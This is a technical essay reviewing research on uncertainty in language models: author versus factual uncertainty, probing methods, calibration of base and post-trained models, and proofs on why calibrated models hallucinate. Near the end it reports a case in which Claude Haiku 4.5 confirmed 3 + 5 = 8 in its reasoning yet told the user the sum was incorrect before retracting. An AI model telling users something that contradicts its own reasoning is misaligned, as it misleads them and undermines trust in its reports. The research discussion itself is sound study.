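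In case A, high semantic entropy is still a useful warning that a sampled answer may be wrong, since three samples in ten will be "Sydney". It is wrong only as a measure of what the model could have answered. Case C is more dangerous, because if 99% of likely authors repeated the falsehood, semantic entropy would fall to 0.08 bits and the false answer would look almost certain. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that most current methods have this problem because they measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and so miss errors that the model makes every time.

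### Asking other models

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution of text. If a small model is unsure of the next token and the larger one is nearly certain, they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both are unsure, they call it "aleatoric-like". In their main experiment, the small model was Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 30 and 65 billion. They tested the models on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, then kept those where the large model's entropy was either below about 0.2 bits or also between 2 and 3.

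Ahdritz and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to predict these labels from the small model alone. The probe ranked a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric-like one 94% of the time with the 30-billion-parameter model as judge, and 93% of the time with the larger judge. Ranking tokens by the small model's entropy was right 54% of the time. Without further training, the probes scored 79% to 88% on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The gap between the two entropy ranges made the task artificially easy. When they closed it, the accuracy of the probe for the 65-billion-parameter judge fell from the mid-80s to about 75%.

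In case A, a larger model can't identify the author either and also predicts about 70/30, so the label is aleatoric-like. This is correct in the sense that the small model isn't missing the fact. Case C gets the same label, which doesn't show that the favoured answer is false. In case B, the label depends on whether the larger model has learned the answer. If it hasn't, missing knowledge is labelled aleatoric-like, a problem that Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge.

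The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. A larger model might identify a newspaper or forum from phrasing that a smaller one doesn't recognise. The larger model would then be confident about the next token where the smaller one wasn't, and the smaller model's uncertainty about the author would be labelled "epistemic". So the probe predicts whether a better model could narrow down the next token, either because it has learned more facts or because it can identify more authors.

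Later work casts some doubt on how general such internal signals are. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answer would be correct. A probe trained on one set usually performed close to chance on the others, although probes trained on one set of mathematics problems often worked on another. Larger models gave no better probes than smaller ones. These results make a single all-purpose signal of ignorance less likely, but they don't contradict Ahdritz and colleagues, who were predicting something different. Tomov and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the epistemic part directly, but these scored only 0.56 to 0.65 on their questions with several answers.

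Another method compares models of similar size and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues tried this with three models, and the score fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.50 or 0.51 on the smaller new set. In case B, three models whose training data contained the same two sentences about a district could all predict 70/30, and the method would measure no ignorance. In case A, models trained on different mixtures of forums and textbooks could give different estimates of how many writers make the mistake, and the method would count that difference as ignorance.

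### Showing the model an answer

A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at someone else's paper. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a measurement. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same prompt, so that it learns to predict the second answer after seeing the first. If an answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$ at the start, and probability $p(y \mid y)$ once the model has seen somebody else give it, their confidence measure is

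$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}.$$

In case A, seeing one writer say "Canberra" doesn't change the model's prediction for the next writer. The probability stays at 70%, so $C = 0.7/0.7 = 1$. In case B, one expert's answer identifies the right town, so if an expert names the favoured town, its probability rises from 70% to 100% and $C = 0.7/1 = 0.7$. Johnson and colleagues proved that, for a model that is calibrated on pairs, the average of $1 - C$ is an upper limit on the share of its answers that no writer would give. In case B this limit is 30%, which is exactly the chance that the favoured town is wrong.

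The method separates A from B, which no function of the original probabilities can do. It fails in case C, where $C = 1$ for the popular falsehood. Writers give that answer, so the falsehood doesn't count as an error under this definition.

The experiments were small. In one, a network with 19 million parameters learned to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared more often in training. Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, and the share of false ones was usually at or below $1 - C$. The measure sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 on a few malformed statements. In another experiment, networks predicted the labels that more than 50 people had given each ambiguous image. The average gap between the estimated and actual squared error was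 0.009 for the best network trained on pairs and 0.039 for the best alternative.

Ordinary text seldom offers two independent continuations of the same prompt, so the method needs special training data. Other researchers have tried to get the same information from existing models by putting an answer into the prompt. The result then depends on whose answer the model takes it to be. The table gives the mutual information between the first and second answers, in bits, for an ideal predictor:

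| Who gives the two answers | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different authors | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| The same author twice | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If the same person wrote both answers, "Sydney" shows that the writer is misinformed and will write "Sydney" again. The second answer then depends on the first in all three cases, so the method can't distinguish them.

Ahdritz and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this analysis. They took a prompt, appended one of the small model's likely next tokens, and placed the result before a fresh copy of the prompt. If the model copied the token, its entropy fell, and they took this as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In a toy version, a network with about 100 million parameters learned to copy the answer when a question always had the same one, and to ignore it when the answer was random each time. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA,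 the test agreed moderately well with the larger models' labels, with a ranking score of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone.

The test depended on placing a marker that separates documents between the two copies. Without it, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that the marker simulates a second document that supplies the missing fact. A new document can also have a new author, which is what the table requires. On Pythia, another family of models, the test scored 0.53 or 0.54 and did no better than entropy.

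Also in 2024, Yadkori and colleagues applied the idea to whole answers, to handle questions with several correct answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer code, lists the steps. They are to sample answers, add them to the prompt, record the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, group the answers by meaning, and compute the mutual information between them. A high value means that earlier answers influence later ones, which is interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

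That interpretation holds only if a model that knows the fact resists a wrong answer in its prompt. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, citing research on how models handle text that conflicts with what they have learned. In their tests the method scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, but 0.53 to 0.60 and 0.56 to 0.66 on the two sets of questions with several answers, practically the same as semantic entropy. Their impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because the method uses how predictions change as well as the predictions. The method failed on six fairly small models, and it could work better on a model more able to judge where an earlier answer came from.

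### Changing the question or the author

Hou and colleagues proposed in 2023 to clarify a question in several ways and compare the model's answers. Differences between the predictions under different clarifications come from the question's ambiguity, and uncertainty that remains within each clarification comes from the model's ignorance. The same calculation works with descriptions of authors in place of clarifications. The entropy of the average prediction, minus the average entropy of the predictions under each description, estimates the author's share $I(Y;A)$ from the previous section. That share distinguishes case B from cases A and C, but it doesn't distinguish A from C. In case C, though, the model gives the true answer when the author is described as a careful expert, which exposes the popular falsehood in a way the methods above don't. The description has to be strong evidence about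 the author, which Andreas's professor prompt may not have been.

The calculation can also count ignorance as uncertainty about the author. Suppose that in case B the model predicts 90/10 after one description of an expert and 50/50 after another, only because the descriptions are phrased differently. The average is still 70/30, but the calculation now attributes 0.15 bits to the author. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) identifies this problem in work on ambiguous questions, where the answers reflect both what the model knows and what the question leaves open. It proposes measuring the spread over interpretations of the question, without asking the model for answers. For authors, that would mean asking the model who is likely to be writing. But a model that considers two geographers equally likely to be the author has one bit of uncertainty about the author even if it has none about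 the capital, so one would still need to know whether the candidates disagree.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats uncertainty caused by a prompt's layout and instructions as epistemic, because a better prompt removes it. It discusses a method that tries several templates and keeps the one with the highest mutual information between questions and answers. The method favours templates that make the model confident on each question while its answers vary from question to question. Since the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, a template that made the model write like someone confidently wrong could score as well as one that made it write like an expert.

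Diagnoses of why a model is uncertain are hard to check. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a system that samples ten responses and has a model diagnose why they disagree. The researchers had no established way to measure the accuracy of these diagnoses, so they clarified the questions and compared how much the uncertainty fell in each category of diagnosis. A rough diagnosis may be enough for practical purposes. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about a question's ambiguity made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors for every model and dataset tested, although the method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

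### Comparing the spread with human disagreement

If the spread in a model's answers comes from the mixture of authors, it should resemble the spread in people's answers. In cases A and C, a survey of the likely authors would show the same 70/30 split, and checking the correct answer would then distinguish A from C. In case B, the experts would all agree, so the model's spread would be wider than theirs.

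Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared models' next-word predictions with the words people supplied, using 2,687 contexts from 55 passages and about 40 people per context. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. Two random halves of the same group of people were 0.42 apart on average, so small samples account for much of the distance. OpenAI's GPT-2 was 0.64 from the human distribution, BLOOM, a far larger base model, was 0.61, and ChatGPT, which is post-trained, was 0.76. Further training GPT-2 on similar passages didn't help. GPT-2 was closest to people where the context left little choice of next word and furthest where their answers varied most.

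Those models date from 2019 to 2022, and much of the spread in next words comes from differences in wording. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) instead used questions with a fixed set of answers in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, made up of 15 base models and their post-trained versions. On 421 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, they compared the models' uncertainty with how evenly a group of older adults had split among the answers. The correlations were mostly weak to moderate, and post-training reduced them. When the models had to write out their answers, the correlation almost disappeared.

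Author uncertainty would produce a positive correlation, but so would shared difficulty. People guessing at an obscure fact give different answers, and a model is less likely to have learned it. On the general-knowledge questions, Moore and colleagues' prompts make shared difficulty the more plausible explanation. Each prompt began with two correctly answered examples, about the chemical symbol for gold and the end of the First World War. Such a text looks like an answer key, so its author would probably answer the next question correctly too.

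Preference questions avoid the problem of missing facts. Moore and colleagues included 8,724 of them, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach, and found a consistent but very weak correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement. However, the prompt began with the same two solved examples, so it again suggested an answer key rather than a survey. The correlation might be stronger if the prompt described the people surveyed.

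The output probabilities may also understate the match with human disagreement. Moore and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict human disagreement on the general-knowledge questions. For Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the correlation reached about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on the output. The probe could be detecting either how many people get a question wrong or how hard the question is. Repeating the comparison with prompts that describe different authors would help separate these. If author uncertainty causes the correlation between the output and human disagreement, describing an expert should weaken it and describing an ordinary quiz-taker should strengthen it. If shared difficulty causes it, the correlation should remain when the prompt describes an expert.

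## Why pretrained models are often right as often as they are confident

On many tests of factual knowledge, when base models give an answer a 70% probability, it is right about 70% of the time. This happens even though base models learn to imitate people, who often overestimate how likely they are to be right. If the 70% describes what writers would write, it is not obvious why it should also match how often the answer is true.

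For *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4, a post-trained model from OpenAI, for the probability of "yes" on 5,000 questions from the prediction-market site Manifold. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. In a November 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that chat models are poorly calibrated but that some base models are perfectly calibrated. The explanation for the base models' calibration seemed simple to dynomight: log loss makes a model's predictions of single tokens calibrated, and this carries over to the percentages it writes.

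A second commenter, Sune, didn't find this intuitive at all. Sune thought that if a prompt began a story about the situation, the share of sampled continuations in which the event happened might well be calibrated. But a model that writes "80%" is predicting which number a person would write there, and that number should be calibrated only if people's numbers are. A third commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model would copy the rounding.

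Part of the puzzle comes from confusing stated confidence with output probabilities. The commenters had in mind a result for the base version of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint it, explain that the possible responses were just the letters A to D, and that the plot compares the model's probabilities for those letters with how often they were correct. People tend to state percentages that are too high, but that habit doesn't directly affect these probabilities because nobody wrote them down. The harder part of the puzzle remains, since a model of people should also reproduce how often they pick the wrong letter.

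### Early measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled each possible answer with a letter and took the model's probability for that letter as its confidence in the answer. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, on school and professional exam questions, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the answer instead of giving a letter.

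When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Neither five nor twenty solved examples from the altered test corrected this bias. The bias might come from calibration to real exams, if "none of the above" is seldom the right answer there, but the solved examples should then have corrected it.

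Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer, put it in a new prompt as a proposed answer, and measured the probability the model gave to "True". Without examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, but with twenty examples they were reasonably well calibrated. In another experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone what share of 30 sampled answers would be right. The predictions were well calibrated on the trivia questions used for training and mostly too low on other kinds of tasks. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. With a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame in the prompt, it predicted 78%.

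A model's predictions of its own success might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Each predicted a success rate about 6 percentage points higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other model answered correctly. So the predictions contained a little information about the particular model.

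These results showed that base models can be calibrated to fact, but not why. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that they had not separated the truth from what people say, and that the difference would matter once AI systems had knowledge that people lack.

### Why log loss favours calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offered an explanation in November 2025 that also covers answers in free text. They represent the grouping of answers by a function $B$, which assigns every possible answer $z$ to a group. For a question $x$, the probability of group $k$ is the sum over its wordings:

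$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A model is semantically calibrated if the most probable group contains the reference answer for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, and likewise at every other level.

Suppose instead that a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. There is then an easy way to lower its log loss, which is to take some probability away from every wording in the top group whenever the semantic confidence is 70%. More generally, let the confidence be $c$ and the share of right answers $a$. If the probability of each wording in the top group is multiplied by $e^{\tau}$, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, the average loss changes by

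$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\!\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau.$$

The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive $\tau$ does. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no other $\tau$ gives a lower loss. In the example, the best factor is $e^{\tau} = 0.64$, which reduces the model's confidence to 60% and saves 0.033 bits per question.

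Nakkiran and colleagues proved in general that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given way of grouping answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its log loss. A calibrated model can still be far from the best possible one, because even a model that predicts poorly can be calibrated if its confidence is low.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so a base model should have no easy adjustments left to make. Earlier theoretical work on neural networks only partly supports this assumption. The assumption also fits the contrast between base models and the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. Developers of language models watch the loss on fresh text and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train image classifiers care about the share of images labelled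 correctly and often continue after the loss on fresh images has started to rise.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model generates text. The adjustment applies to whole answers, but a language model can only change the probability of the next token. Suppose the model gives 70% to answers that mean Canberra and 30% to answers that mean Sydney, and needs to change this to 60% and 40%. An answer can begin with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "It's", and the split after "It's" is also 70/30. For the first word, the model has to multiply the probability of "Canberra" by 0.86 and that of "Sydney" by 1.33, but keep the probability of "It's" the same. If the answer begins with "It's", the model should make the adjustment at the next word.

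To do this, the model needs to estimate, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to lead to a Canberra answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if those estimates are available, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. The model only has to predict its own distribution over answers, without identifying the correct one. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make a similar kind of prediction about their own success rates.

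If this explanation is right, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can tell from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. It should be less well calibrated when it writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), because on a hard problem it can't predict the result of the reasoning. Calibration may also fail after post-training with an objective other than log loss, since the link between calibration and loss no longer applies.

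Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, using school mathematics problems and three styles of response. They gave each model a small set of extra parameters and trained it to name its eventual answer directly from the question. For chain of thought, this meant predicting the outcome of the reasoning without doing it. The models that learned to predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. The models using chain of thought failed, as did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test covered only 15 combinations of size and style from one family of models, but it didn't use the correct answers to the problems, so the researchers could predict calibration without knowing how often a model was right.

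### What the experiments found

In their main study, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets covered school mathematics, mathematics mostly at competition level, trivia, and factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The researchers asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets, chain of thought. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and compared the semantic confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

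| Model and style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Well calibrated on all four datasets |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained, short answer or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured probabilities for lettered options, whereas this study grouped free-text answers. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more from sample to sample, so its measured confidence is correspondingly lower.

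The underconfidence with chain of thought comes partly from how the study measured confidence. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 samples on every problem, and its errors are scattered over many numbers. The most common answer is then always right, but the model's semantic confidence in it is only 60%. Base models came close to this pattern on the school problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues helped identify which kind of post-training harms calibration by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. These were the base model, a version trained further on demonstrations of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that people or a grader preferred. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, and that version stayed better calibrated, like the base model. DPO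 doesn't use log loss in this way, and the version trained with it was significantly miscalibrated. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version attributes miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but the Mistral comparison supports the narrower claim in the earlier abstract, which attributed it to reinforcement learning.

Other studies find that post-training makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whether or not the prompt used a chat format. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model trained on human preferences looked very miscalibrated, but simply raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probabilities out, largely fixed the problem on three tests.

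*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base models as a source of confidence scores for five post-trained Qwen3 models. The scores did worse than self-consistency, which measures how far sampled answers agree. This result limits how useful base probabilities are for correcting other models' confidence. It is weaker evidence against base models being calibrated on their own answers, because a base model can be calibrated on those and still be a poor judge of a reasoning model's answers.

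### The author is an answer key

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the model has to predict the benchmark's reference answer, and their theorem is about the distribution of questions paired with reference answers. The author the model has to predict is therefore whoever compiled the answer key. Since the key is almost always right, matching it amounts to matching the facts.

This resolves most of the LessWrong puzzle. A base model imitates people, but the people who compile answer keys have usually looked the answers up. They give the right answer even where a typical person would guess, so a model predicting their answers spreads its probability over several options mainly because it hasn't learned the fact. This is like case B in the earlier sections, where the expert names the right town and the model hasn't learned which town that is.

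The argument does not extend to percentages that a model writes. Answer keys seldom include anyone's estimate of the chance that the answers are right. When a base model writes "I'm 80% sure", it is predicting the number that some writer would choose, as Sune pointed out. Nakkiran and colleagues left open whether written percentages can also become calibrated through training.

Strictly, the theorem applies only if such adjustments can't further reduce the loss on the questions researchers use for testing. But base models train on much more than trivia quizzes or school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had trained on each of these datasets, if the questions and the prompt resemble something in that text. They expect TruthfulQA to be an exception, because ordinary text often repeats popular misconceptions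 that its answer key marks as wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered options. A list that puts a misconception next to its correction looks like a test, and whoever writes a test usually knows which option is right. The same question without options could come from a forum where people repeat the misconception. This explanation would reconcile the result with the exception that Nakkiran and colleagues expect, but neither group tested it.

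To be calibrated on each kind of text separately, a model must also be able to tell which kind it is reading. Suppose half the texts containing certain questions are answer keys, which are always right, and the other half are forum posts, which are right 40% of the time. A model that can't distinguish them might give the right answer a probability of 70% in both. That is perfectly calibrated when averaged over all the texts, but it is 30 points too low for the keys and 30 points too high for the posts. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar point more generally, and consider their datasets easy to tell apart.

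The five solved examples help the model infer who is writing. Suppose it starts with even odds between an answer key and an ordinary quiz-taker who gets 70% of such questions right. Five correct answers are $(1/0.7)^5 \approx 6$ times as likely from the key, which raises the probability of the key to 86%. If the questions are so hard that the quiz-taker gets only 20% of them right, the factor is $5^5 = 3{,}125$, and the key is almost certain. The calculation assumes that the model knows the five answers, since it can't otherwise recognise them as correct. The layout is evidence even when the model doesn't know the answers. An author who answers five questions in the same terse format, with no hesitation or argument, is probably not posting on a forum.

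Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved when they gave the model five examples instead of none, as one would expect if the examples identify the author. But examples also show the model the answer format, which could instead explain the improvement. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the format the same and replacing some of the correct answers with common mistakes.

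### A hundred known answers

Good calibration cannot by itself show that a model is uncertain about the facts. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 two-choice questions but can't tell who is writing. On 70 of them, 70% of the relevant texts give the true answer and 30% give a popular mistake. On the other 30, the proportions are reversed.

The model matches the texts, so it gives 70% to its top answer on every question. The top answer is true on the first 70 questions and false on the other 30. So the model is 70% confident and right 70% of the time. This is perfect calibration to fact, even though none of the model's uncertainty is about the world. The table compares it with a model that is sure it is predicting an answer key but has learned only part of what it needs.

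| | Knows every fact, unsure of the author | Sure of the author, unsure of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 70% | 70% |
| Top answers that are right | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Right answers after strong evidence of a careful author | 100 | 70 |
| Confidence after the same evidence | about 100% | 70% |

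We can tell the two models apart by changing the author implied by the prompt, but not by comparing their reliability diagrams. The difference matters a lot to users, because the first model would answer every question correctly if the prompt implied an author who knew the answers.

The first model's calibration is a coincidence. If the popular mistake led on only 10 questions instead of 30, the model would still give 70% to each top answer but would be right on 90 of the 100, so it would be underconfident by 20 points. For it to be calibrated at every level, the majority of writers would have to be right on 60% of the questions where 60% of them agree, on 80% of the questions where 80% agree, and so on. Log loss on ordinary text does not make this happen, but log loss on an answer key directly penalises any gap between confidence and accuracy.

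That makes the coincidence an unlikely explanation for what Nakkiran and colleagues found, because it would have to occur on four quite different datasets and in more than two dozen base models, and track the models' differing accuracy. The solved examples in their prompts are a simpler explanation. Some author uncertainty may well remain in those results. A model that knew an answer but gave 5% of the weight to mistaken authors would be underconfident by at most five percentage points, and a little overconfidence elsewhere could offset that in the average.

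### Errors from text without errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proved that even if every author in the training text is reliable, a calibrated base model will still produce falsehoods if it has to learn facts that follow no pattern. In a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, they also argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. That argument concerns training after the base model.

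Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Someone draws a statement, half the time from the training distribution and half the time at random from $E$, and asks whether it is valid. The base model can serve as the classifier: the answer is yes if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and no otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often this classifier is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of the model's own output that is false satisfies

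$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The inequality follows from counting two kinds of classifier mistake. The first is a false statement above the threshold. Each of these has a probability greater than $1/|E|$, so the model generates them at least as often as they appear among the random errors shown to the classifier. The second is a valid statement below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, it generates statements below the threshold as often as they occur in the training text. At most $|V|$ of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output and the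 rest of what it generates below the threshold must be false.

Kalai and colleagues use the same argument as Nakkiran and colleagues to explain why $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some factor would lower the log loss. A small $\delta$ requires very little knowledge, since a model that gave the same probability to every statement would have a $\delta$ of zero.

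The bound is most informative for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Under a rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the probability that the next case is new is roughly the share of cases so far that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text belong to people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text, and the model can do little but guess.

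For $N$ training examples, a share $\text{sr}$ of facts that appear once, and at least $|E_c|$ wrong answers per question, Kalai and colleagues proved that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

There are 364 wrong dates for each birthday, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With $\text{sr} = 20\%$ and a hundred million examples, the bound for a calibrated model is 18%. With a million examples it is about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to $\text{sr}$, so the bound can't be raised much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had reached similar conclusions for a simpler setting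 without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

These errors are compatible with good calibration. If a model's training data doesn't include someone's birthday, the model can give every date a probability of 1/365, and each date will be right once in 365 times. Its semantic confidence is as low as it should be, but almost any date sampled from it is false. The sampled text looks just like a date the model learned in training, because the writers it imitates knew the date and stated it without hedging.

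A pretrained model also imitates how often writers admit ignorance. Suppose that the training text answers a birthday question with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. For an unfamiliar person, a calibrated model gives 10% to "I don't know" and about 0.25% to each date, so sampling produces a false date about 90% of the time. But "I don't know" is the most likely single answer, so a program that always picked the most probable complete answer would choose it. For Einstein, the right date would have a probability of 90%, and the same program would choose that. The program avoids the errors but is no longer calibrated, because it doesn't produce answers in the proportions found in the text. Kalai and colleagues stress that falsehoods are inevitable only for calibrated base models, and that a system with a database of answers could decline any question outside it.

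The theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) emphasises the first assumption. No rule gives the year *The Shining* came out, so a model has to learn it from text that mentions it, but a model can work out many other facts from principles it has learned. So questions about arithmetic or chemistry may have much lower error rates than the share of facts seen once would suggest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound in the earlier version by Kalai and Vempala becomes vacuous once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless an assumption is added about the probabilities of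 unseen facts.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) studied the relationship empirically and considered treating the earlier bound as an equation for predicting the error rate from miscalibration and the share of facts seen once. The coefficients varied widely with the data and with the type and size of the model, so Miao and Kearns drew only qualitative conclusions. The theory is a good reason to expect more errors on rarely mentioned arbitrary facts, but we can't yet use it to predict how many a particular model will make.

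Real training data also contains text by people who are mistaken, which the proof excludes. Kalai and colleagues expect such text to raise the error rate, but they do not formally analyze how models copy popular errors. Their definition of an error also depends only on the prompt and the response, so it does not account for context missing from the prompt. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

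## What the model knows and what the imitated author believes

A language model can write a false sentence because it lacks the fact, or because it is imitating an author who either lacks the fact or knows it and deliberately writes something else. The character in the earlier example says that water boils at 50°C. If the model has only the wrong figure, it will write 50°C whoever is speaking. If only the character is mistaken, a chemist in the next scene can give the right figure, but the character will expect a pan at 60°C to be bubbling. If the character is lying, the chemist still gives the right figure, and the character, when alone, waits for the pan to reach 100°C.

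Marks and colleagues use the example to ask when an assistant's odd mistake would count against their theory that chatbot users are talking to a character. The mistake fits the theory whether or not the novelist, who represents the model, knew the true figure. Their explanations don't distinguish a character's lie from a character's honest mistake, because the novelist knows the truth in both cases.

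They attribute assistants' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" to the model's own ignorance. Ignorance can't explain another of their examples. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user that the sum was incorrect, and then took that back. Their best guess is that the model expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable but also expects it to say "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions.

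A false sentence looks the same whether the model lacks the relevant fact or is imitating an author who believes something false. To find the cause, researchers have varied what the text implies about its author and checked whether the network's internal activations encode the fact.

### How models track an author's reliability

TruthfulQA was the first to show that models copy popular errors. Larger models were generally less truthful on its questions than smaller ones, as Joshi, Rando and colleagues recount in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). We would expect this if larger models are better at predicting what people write. A follow-up in 2022 found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

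Joshi and colleagues proposed that reliable sources resemble one another, for example in writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model could then learn a "truthful persona" from text that never labels anything as true or false. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and trained linear probes on its activations from before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than guessing. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) This is weak evidence that the model was tracking authors. The probe may have detected that a question's wording suggested its writer believed a myth, but it may instead have detected that the question was hard for the model, which could also predict whether the answer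 would be truthful.

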